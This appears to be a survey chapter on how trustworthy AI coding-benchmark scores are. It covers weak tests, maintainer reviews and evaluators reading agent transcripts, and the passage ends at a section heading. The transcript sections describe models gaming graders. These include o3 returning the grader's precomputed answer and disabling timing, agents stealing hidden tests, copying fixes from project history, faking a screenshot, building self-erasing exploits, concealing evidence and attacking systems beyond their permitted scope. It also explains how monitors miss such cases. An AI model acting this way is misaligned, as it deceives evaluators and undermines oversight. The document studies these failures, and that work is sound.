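With a sample of 100, the rate for all of V2 could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%. Rajan treats 23 as a minimum, because a better attacker or more attempts would probably find more. On another 35 tasks, the model produced a passing patch that the additional checks could not show to be right or wrong. If all of those were wrong, the rate would be 58%. The count could also be too high, because AI models made every judgment that a patch was wrong, and no person reviewed the cases. A model could have written an additional test that the reference patch passes but the instructions do not justify.

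The result depends not only on the tests but also heavily on the model used to attack them. Rajan also ran an attack on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, showing the model part of the reference patch. On the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference for 22% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 58%.

It also sets a demanding standard. An honest programmer would be unlikely to submit a table of 16 answers, and anyone who has seen tests with a fixed list of inputs can always special-case them to some extent. But the model did not always need to see the tests. Rajan counted 30 hacks on the 23 tasks, with one attempt per task in each setting, so on about seven tasks the model's hacks succeeded whether or not it could see the tests.

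The V2 team had already removed or repaired 34 tasks in the category that includes weak tests. If 23% of the 642 remaining tasks are hackable, the team missed about 148, or around 80% of all such tasks (75% to 86%, allowing for the sample size). This figure is rough because the two teams defined weak tests differently, but the V2 team was clearly much better at finding unfair tests than weak ones.

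The review methods help explain the difference. One of the V2 audits used real attempts but examined only the failures. The other compared the instructions with the tests by reading them. A reader can easily conclude that a test is adequate because it covers a security option. The test's weakness becomes obvious once somebody writes a patch that blocks only the tested arguments.

### Which figures can be compared

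| Audit | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacurve | About 900 attempts on 30 tasks, with an AI judge | Wrong verdicts | 8.5% false passes, 24% false fails |
| OpenAI, agent route | 286 flagged tasks, with repeated AI investigations and a researcher's decision | Broken tasks | 200 of 731 (27.4%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 tasks, with five engineers each | Broken tasks | 249 of 731 (34.1%) |
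| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 tasks, read by two AI judges | Tests that reject a reasonable fix | 258 of 731 (35%) |
| *SWEPatchTest* | All 731 tasks, scored by AI, with a human check of the outcomes | Tests below a quality cut-off | 270 of 731 (37%) |
| Yao and colleagues | 751 passing attempts, with new tests for each | Passes that violate a requirement | 219 of 751 (29.2%) |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 tasks, with AI audits, 404 engineer hours and a final review | Tasks repaired or discarded | 480 of 731 (66%) |
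| Rajan | 100 of the 642 repaired tasks, with two attacks on each | Tasks that accept a wrong patch | 23 of 100 |

The percentages broadly rise with the depth of review, but most of them measure different things. The Datacurve and TestJack figures count attempts, while the others count tasks. When attempts are counted, one bad task can contribute many errors or none, depending on what the models wrote. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that are too strict, and Rajan only for tests that are too lenient, so their rates could both be right and apply largely to different tasks. The 66% includes small corrections to grading scripts that may never have changed a verdict.

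OpenAI's two reviews allow the cleanest comparison because they covered the same 286 tasks and the same types of flaw. The review by five engineers per task found about 25% more broken tasks than the review by agents and a researcher, and more than twice as many with weak tests. Even so, the engineers' 9.4% for weak tests looks low next to Rajan's result, in which the estimated 148 tasks still hackable and the 34 that the V2 team dealt with make up about 25% of the original benchmark. Some of the gap comes from definitions. OpenAI counted a task under weak tests only if that was its most common label, while Rajan counted any task that a determined attacker could fool. The rest could be tasks that OpenAI's engineers misjudged, or tasks they never saw because they were among the 445 that its filter cleared.

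## Project maintainers re-reviewing patches that had passed

New tests can show that a patch gives the wrong result for some input, but not whether a project would want the code. In March 2026 METR published a study in which maintainers, who make that decision, reviewed AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They accepted only about 40% of the patches that had passed the hidden tests. They also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their own projects had once merged, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the tests were wrong to pass a patch.

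### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing framework pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The AI patches came from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging from METR's counts by model, 265 of the 296 patches had passed the hidden tests.

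METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, and asked the maintainers to review it as they normally would. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written it. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

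Some of the conditions favoured the AI. METR deleted leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because the agents hadn't been told to write any. Each maintainer might see several models' patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

### Adjusting for the rejected human patches

The control group was 47 randomly chosen original human patches, all of which had passed the tests and been merged into the project. The maintainers accepted about 32 of them, though they would have accepted nearly all if they had applied the same standard as the original reviewers. They rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close to acceptable.

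METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The automated test scores stay the same because every human patch passes those tests.

The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7). These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed, or a little over 40% after adjustment. METR describes the adjusted result as "roughly half".

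The standard error does not include the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so METR's data cannot show whether pytest's larger gap comes from weaker tests or a stricter reviewer.

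### Bad style and broken code

A maintainer may reject a patch because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions, but the hidden tests were never meant to check style. The tests have missed something if the patch does not fix the reported problem, which METR calls a core functionality failure, or if it breaks other code.

METR charts the reasons for rejection by model but doesn't give percentages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had core functionality failures. With Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing with poor code quality, so the acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*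 quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

METR did publish figures for each model on a related measure, the time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
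| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The maintainers' figures are rough because too few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long to fit the curve precisely. A correct but untidy patch also counts as a failure. GPT-5's drop from 39 minutes to 2 is therefore probably due largely to its code quality, and is weak evidence that its patches didn't work.

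The control group allows an upper estimate of the false-pass rate, but the published figures set no lower limit. If the maintainers rejected every patch that didn't work, and rejected working AI patches at least as often as human ones, then at most about 42% of the passing patches were wrong. Accepting the other 58% at the human patches' rate of 68% would give the observed 40% acceptance. Because of uncertainty in the control group, the limit could be anywhere from 27% to 51%. If the AI's style was worse than the human programmers', as METR's comments on GPT-5 suggest, the true rate is below the limit.

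### Patches the tests had wrongly rejected

METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch the tests rejected. The 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, provide a small check of this assumption. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue (3.7%), and METR got similar results after correcting for this rate.

The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample. With one case in 27, the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would shrink the adjusted gap by about half. METR also cited the 2024 human screening to defend its assumption, but OpenAI's re-audit had found that many tests that reject valid fixes had passed that screening.

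### How far the result applies

The reviewers had no automated checks to run, whereas maintainers normally see whether a patch passes the project's full tests and style checks before they read it. Without this, they may have missed that some patches break distant parts of the code. They may also have recognised some human patches, because those are still in their projects. That would have raised the 68% and made the AI look worse by comparison.

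METR also notes that the AI got only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. An agent might need only a minute to rename a variable or use an existing function at a maintainer's request. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

The study covers one benchmark, one agent set-up and models released up to late 2025. The models' progress over that period is hard to judge from five data points. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best when released. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* found that a flat line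 predicts the five acceptance rates better than METR's rising one, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The five data points support that conclusion no better than they support METR's trend.

### METR's smaller study of 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier review of longer tasks, which had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. Fifteen tasks came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR left out several runs in which the agent had found the original human fix on GitHub.

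METR's own staff, rather than maintainers, then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks. None was ready to merge, although four had passed the tests. Of those four, one had a core functionality failure, three had documentation problems, and none included adequate tests. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable.

One wrong patch among four that passed gives a false-pass rate of 25%, but the sample is too small to establish the true rate, and METR advised against taking the study's absolute numbers too seriously. The individual reviews are more informative. In one task, the agent wrote a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's version returns the list afterwards, while the human version returns nothing. No test covers this difference, and the instructions don't specify which behaviour is right,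 so even a careful reviewer could not call the patch wrong.

### Running accepted patches against more tests

Running accepted patches against tests that the benchmark left out can also reveal false passes, and it takes less work than maintainer review. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) tested 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each project's whole test suite instead of the few files the benchmark uses, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

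*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) then used a language model to write tests that would separate each AI patch from the reference patch. A test counted if it gave consistent results under one patch and failed under the other. Such tests existed for 260 patches (29.6%), and the full test suites had caught only 45 of these.

A patch can differ from the reference patch and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for SymPy. A user had reported that creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off produced an error about imaginary coordinates. The AI's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the error but also let the program accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

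In one undecided case, a plotting library crashed when a user tried to save a figure to a file. The AI's patch and the human patch both stopped the crash, but they left the reloaded figure in different states, and the issue did not specify which state was correct.

Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. They extrapolated from the 22 wrong patches to all 260 suspicious ones, which gives about 74, and added 23 that only the full test suites had caught. If every patch whose correctness the issue text does not settle was also wrong, the same calculation gives 31%.

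### Why stronger tests give such different rates

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to write extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where an AI patch and the reference patch gave different results. They found inadequate tests in only 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches were wrong. The grading program also misread some test logs, for instance when a test's name ran over two lines. Fixing both problems exposed 169 patches that had wrongly passed, but the top agent's score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

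*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, added tests for lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It also used a model to produce deliberately faulty versions of the reference patch that still passed the existing tests, then added tests to reject them. Together, these additions rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, the roughly 20% mentioned earlier. The UTBoost tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, or 1%, so a low count of false passes can mean that the added tests were weak.

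Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Through manual review, the SWE-ABS team found and corrected tests in 53 tasks that required incidental details of the reference patch. Excluding those tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15% of those tested. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the new test uses a numeric database password, and 25 patches fail because they do not convert it to text. The issue is about changing how Django passes the password to another program and, according to the paper's summary, does not mention numeric passwords. A maintainer might have accepted those patches.

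*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an even higher rate on SWE-bench Verified, where an AI auditor overturned 26.8% of the passes by writing tests that the reference patch passed and the agent's patch failed. Yao and colleagues refuted only 7.6% on the same benchmark, but they also required a second agent to agree that the instructions called for the tested behaviour. The models differed too, but this extra requirement probably explains much of the gap.

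### Do maintainers and extra tests agree?

| Check on patches that had passed | Share rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Full project test suites (Wang and colleagues) | 7.8% |
| New tests and inspection by hand (Wang and colleagues) | 11%, or 31% if all undecided patches are wrong |
| Stronger tests (Yu, Cao and colleagues) | 20% |
| AI auditor's tests (*SWE-Proof*) | 26.8% |
| Maintainers, adjusted (METR) | about 42%, including poor style |
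| Maintainers, unadjusted (METR) | about 60%, including poor style |

The two methods give compatible results, but neither confirms the other's estimate. Most of the test-based rates fall between 8% and 27%, below the limit of about 42% from METR's control group. If those rates are accurate, between a third and nine-tenths of the maintainers' rejections were about style, personal judgement or faults that no test covered. None of these studies ran the extra tests on the patches the maintainers reviewed, so they don't show how often both methods reject the same patches.

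There are some signs that the SWE-ABS tests and METR's maintainers measure different things. With a simple agent set-up, the tests rejected about 25% of the passing patches from both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, while the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality much worse than Claude Opus 4's. The tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 80% of Sphinx tasks, 47% of pytest tasks and 28% of scikit-learn tasks. The maintainers also found the smallest gap in scikit-learn, but they found the largest in pytest, not Sphinx.

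Wang and colleagues' data also give a rough miss rate for the hidden tests. Their three agents made 1,500 attempts, of which 623 failed. If the 623 failing patches were all wrong, and so were 11% of the 877 that passed, the tests missed about 97 of 720 wrong patches, or 13%. Counting all the undecided patches as wrong raises this to 30%.

Generating extra tests cost only about $1.60 per task in model fees for UTBoost and $2.50 for SWE-ABS, and anyone can reuse the tests on a new model's patches. A maintainer, by contrast, has to review every new patch separately. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes an attempt to make maintainers' judgement reusable too. More than 20 maintainers helped define what counts as mergeable in their projects, which took about 40 hours of work per task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader combines hidden tests with a list of criteria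 covering correctness, damage to other code, style and project conventions. Cognition, which sells coding agents, reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro.

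## Evaluators reading transcripts of their own tests

Maintainers and extra tests check the finished code, which may not show how the model produced it. An organisation that runs its own evaluations can also read the transcripts, and it usually knows its tasks well enough to recognise an honest solution. METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, have both described how they do this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. METR's estimate of the length of task one model could handle ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

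### How METR caught o3

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described how METR staff had found exploits by OpenAI's o3. METR had already tried its tasks on people and AI agents, partly to make the tasks hard to cheat on. The people were paid more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who used the kind of exploit it later saw from models.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast graphics-processor program to compute running totals of a list of numbers. The grader had already worked out the correct answer for comparison. o3's program searched the functions that were running, found the grader's answer and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the grader's clock wait for the graphics processor to finish. The grader therefore recorded a correct answer and a run time of almost zero.

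When the program could not find a precomputed answer, it did the real calculation. Someone who tried it outside the grader would have seen ordinary results at an ordinary speed. The code itself gave the trick away, because o3 had written a comment in it: "if we can see the pre-computed reference tensor we simply return it". (A tensor is a block of numbers.)

METR used two filters to find such runs. The first looked for unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. This doesn't work on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, because scores can't exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail. A fraudulent pass therefore looks the same as an honest one. For HCAST, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read o3's outputs and report suspected cheating. Both filters flagged many innocent runs, so people reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

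METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program there. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR used a different scaffold.

METR also searched RE-Bench more thoroughly than HCAST. After the score filter found cheating in three task families, METR read every o3 run in those families. This turned up far more cases than the filter had, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. On HCAST, people reviewed only what the monitor had flagged. Some of the 43-fold difference may therefore come from how METR searched.

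Both percentages can include failed attempts, which don't inflate a score, so neither is a false-pass rate. METR also had to decide what to count as reward hacking. In one task, it counted o3's frequent attempts to read the answers to programming-contest problems from files that did not exist, although these attempts could not have worked. It left out another task, in which models used forbidden operations, because it could not tell whether they were exploiting a lax scorer or had forgotten the rule.

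### Checking one filter against the other

To see how much each filter missed, METR applied both to a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People confirmed five cases of reward hacking:

| | Monitor found it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Score filter found it | 2 | 1 |
| Score filter missed it | 2 | Unknown |

The score filter missed two of the five known cases and the monitor missed one. The true miss rates could be higher, because both may have missed other cases. A standard calculation from the overlap between the cases each caught suggests about one such case. METR concluded that its published rates might be significant underestimates. It described the monitor as crude and thought a much more accurate one was feasible.

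The table's accuracy also depends on whether the human reviewers judged the flagged runs correctly. METR found runs easy to judge when the model had spelled out its strategy, as o3 did in its code comment. Other runs required familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code, for example to tell a clever optimisation from a hack that only works on the test. METR warned that it might lose confidence in its manual reviews as models improve.

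METR tested another filter on o3's reasoning, which OpenAI normally keeps private. OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that it was about reward hacking. The random cases were a check on what the classifier had missed, but 10 are too few to show much. Even if a quarter of the unflagged queries had involved reward hacking, a random sample of 10 would have had about a 6% chance of including none of them.

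Telling o3 not to cheat did not remove the need to read its transcripts. METR added different instructions to one RE-Bench task and checked, 20 times for each version, whether o3's first response included a plan to hack the grader. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results. o3 planned to cheat 80% of the time with the original prompt and also when told "Please do not cheat". The rate was 70% when the prompt said not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 trials each, these differences could be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

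### Cheating on the longest tasks

By 2026, transcript review was a standard part of METR's evaluations. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. An agent attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in total. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, then several human reviewers check those runs and change the scores where necessary. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, including technical setup and restarts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* adds that METR had improved the monitors, which also look for models that deliberately underperform.

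METR had also repaired the tasks. In January 2026, it announced a new version of its task suite, which had grown from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). It had removed 15 of the original tasks and rewritten the definitions of another 40, together nearly a third of the originals, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the tasks were easy to reward-hack.

Cheating remained common after these changes. The 16% figure comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Of every 100 long runs that looked successful, at least 16 were false passes. The true number is higher if the reviewers missed any.

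The 0.7% for o3 is a share of all HCAST runs, including short tasks and failures, while the 16% is a share of apparent successes on the longest tasks, so comparing them cannot show a rise over time. METR did write in its progress report that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, either to complete them or to appear to. If so, cheating will be most common on hard tasks, which are the most important ones for measuring a strong model.

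Reward hacking rates also vary greatly between tasks. Rogero quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. The model used elaborate methods to try to steal the grading criteria from the testing software.

Some agents also tried to hide what they had done. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents in METR's report in which agents overreached, deceived their operators or both. One agent created a fake screenshot. Another designed an exploit that would erase itself after running. A reviewer who looked only at the final files could miss that exploit, but a full transcript would include the step in which the agent wrote it.

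### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's reviewers found a higher rate of cheating than for any public model they had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

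METR's main result is the time horizon, the measure it also used in its study with maintainers. To calculate it, METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
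|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs. The long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50% for a strong model. If the cheating runs count as successes, the model passes most of the long tasks, and the estimated crossing point lies far beyond what the suite can reliably measure. If METR leaves them out, several of the most informative long tasks have no data. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

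None of the three treatments shows what the model could do without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure is fair for that run, but the model might have solved the task if it had tried, so 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate. Leaving the runs out amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on other tasks of similar length. This is too generous if models cheat mainly when they are stuck, which Rogero considers possible. Any exploit that the reviewers missed counts as a success in all three rows.

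A few wrong verdicts could matter because the suite has few long tasks. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and six attempts at each gives at most 186 runs. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, whether or not the model cheated.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The transcript review had shown that the automatic score was unusable, but METR could not derive a reliable score from the review either.

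OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve this report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on confidential information. The companies had no such veto over the *Frontier Risk Report*, but they could withdraw without public notice or have information removed. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

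### AISI's manual reviews

The UK institute, AISI, reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports on cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. The model may hack only certain parts of the system. AISI counts it as cheating if the model goes beyond those limits or breaks an explicit rule to take a shortcut to its goal.

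AISI measured how often this happened using an AI monitor that read each transcript and labelled both the whole run and individual actions. The team revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the measured rates as minimums.

Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, although AISI had not prompted any of them to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the flag. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones. AISI thinks the developer's training methods have a large influence on how often a model cheats.

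AISI had set up one test incorrectly, which made it impossible to pass. The model kept looking for other ways to succeed, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

These rates count attempts, so a high rate need not mean a badly inflated score. Rogero describes how Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6's runs on BrowseComp, a test that gives the model internet access. The model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented 18 such attempts, and only two succeeded.

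AISI also tested two cheaper ways to detect cheating. The first was to ask the model whether it had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Models did not reliably disclose cheating, and their responses described it as wrong less than half the time. Some responses described the action as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

The second approach was to read the model's written reasoning. Models often cheated without mentioning it there. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write at each step, and it rarely wrote any for the step where it cheated. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. These results only partly fit METR's experience with o3, whose reasoning had usually matched what it said openly. Reviewers of newer models have to rely more on the actions themselves.

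### What a clean review can support

AISI states that "to the best of our knowledge, no model has successfully cheated" in its published results, where "successfully" means that nobody caught the cheating. The statement does not cover failed attempts or unpublished results.

An evaluator that corrects every case of cheating it finds can always truthfully say that it knows of no remaining cheating, however much its reviewers miss. Suppose that the model cheated in 50 of 1,000 passing runs. If the reviewers catch 45, 5 of the remaining passes are false, or about 0.5%. If they catch only 10, 40 are false, or about 4%. The value of AISI's statement therefore depends on the miss rate of its manual review, for which its article gives no figure.

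AISI tested the monitor on cases that people had already found, so the test does not fill this gap. If reviewers overlook a certain kind of cheating, the test set will contain no examples of it, and the monitor could miss every such case and still appear accurate.

There is good reason to trust the statement for obvious cheating. A model is very unlikely to guess a flag, so a reviewer can look for where the flag first appears in the transcript and check how the model obtained it. If it came from a web page or the evaluation software, the preceding steps should usually show that. A program that runs suspiciously fast is harder to judge, because the reviewer has to understand how the program works.

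Transcripts are less useful when a model recalls a solution from its training data, as models sometimes did on SWE-bench Verified. AISI would not count this as cheating, because every action would be within the rules, but the score would overstate how well the model can solve new problems.

To estimate how much reviewers missed, a separate team could re-read a random sample of the runs that the first reviewers cleared, as Northcutt and colleagues did with unflagged photographs. An evaluator could also add known cases of cheating to the runs under review and count how many its reviewers catch. Either method would take time, and AISI notes that faster model releases already put pressure on evaluators to finish quickly.

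### Can reviewers trust the transcript?

All of these reviews assume that the transcript is a complete and accurate record. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR in October, Rein (2026) argues that evaluators should stop assuming this. AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. But an agent that can tamper with the logging software could remove such evidence. Rein therefore recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record and display them.

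How quickly people notice misconduct has varied. In one incident that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In another, which Rogero describes, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the system crashed in July 2026. Some of its agents then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, over several days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor examined how the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

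Evaluators who read transcripts after a test can correct its score, but they cannot undo what the agent did. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what the task called for, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around the start of October, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of runs.

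The evidence available to reviewers may also be getting worse. Since May, AISI had used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

A fall in detected cheating may not mean that models are behaving better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If a future model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether a model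 has improved or only become better at hiding misconduct, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

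## Audits of passing runs on public coding benchmarks

Many public coding benchmarks consist of bugs that programmers have already fixed. An agent that finds the published fix can copy it and pass. Better tests will not prevent this, because the copied code is correct. An auditor can tell that the agent did not work out the answer only by reading the transcript.

METR and AISI look for such runs in their own evaluations. In 2026, Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, and Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, looked for them on public benchmarks. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. But when Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without them.

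### Fixes left in the project's history

SWE-bench's software prepares each task by downloading the project with its full change history, then resetting the files to their state before the fix. The history can still contain later changes, including the reference patch.

The benchmark's builders had written code to hide the later history and believed it was enough. When Epoch AI repackaged the SWE-bench environments, it warned that "a sophisticated cheating model" might still reach the later changes, but thought this was unlikely to be a problem yet.

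In 2025, users reported transcripts in which agents had looked up the fix. In one, the agent noted that later versions of pytest no longer had the bug and decided to apply the same change. Members of the SWE-bench team said they had read many transcripts without noticing the problem, because only recent models had begun exploiting it. They suggested that reward-based training might have taught models to do so. They repaired the environments and said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs. But that estimate came from a quick, preliminary search, and nobody had an automatic way to check the older transcripts.

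In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a comparison of submitted patches with the reference patches. A script ignored comments and counted a match only if every part of the reference patch appeared word for word in the AI's patch. The average submission to SWE-bench Verified matched on 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of 500. The highest rate was 13%, apart from one submission at 78.7%. That submission contained patches for 2,236 tasks instead of 500, and the extra ones were probably reference patches that someone had included by mistake. Only 16 of its patches for the 500 tasks that counted were matches.

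A model can write a patch that matches the reference patch without copying it, because a short fix may be the obvious one. When Rajan repeated his attack on SWE-bench Verified's tests without showing Claude Sonnet 5.5 any of the reference patch, 28 of Claude's 91 passing patches were essentially the same as the reference, though the model may have memorized some of them in training.

An agent can also copy a fix without matching it word for word, so an exact text comparison would not flag the copy. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on SWE-Bench Pro in which GPT-5.6 read the reference solution in the project's history. It then submitted a nearly identical version with different quotation marks and slightly more compact code.

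The leak continued after the 2025 repair. Dan and colleagues cite reports of it in SWE-Bench Pro from 2025 and 2026. Poolside, an AI developer, stated in its May 2026 *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, through the project's history or a web search. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents using both routes. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other routes.

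A repair can also look complete when it is not. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI tested one repair that removed access to the history but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere in the environment. The recorded exploit failed as intended when they replayed it, but when they had agents attempt the task afresh, one of seven attempts found and read the other copy.

### An invented constant that produced the right output

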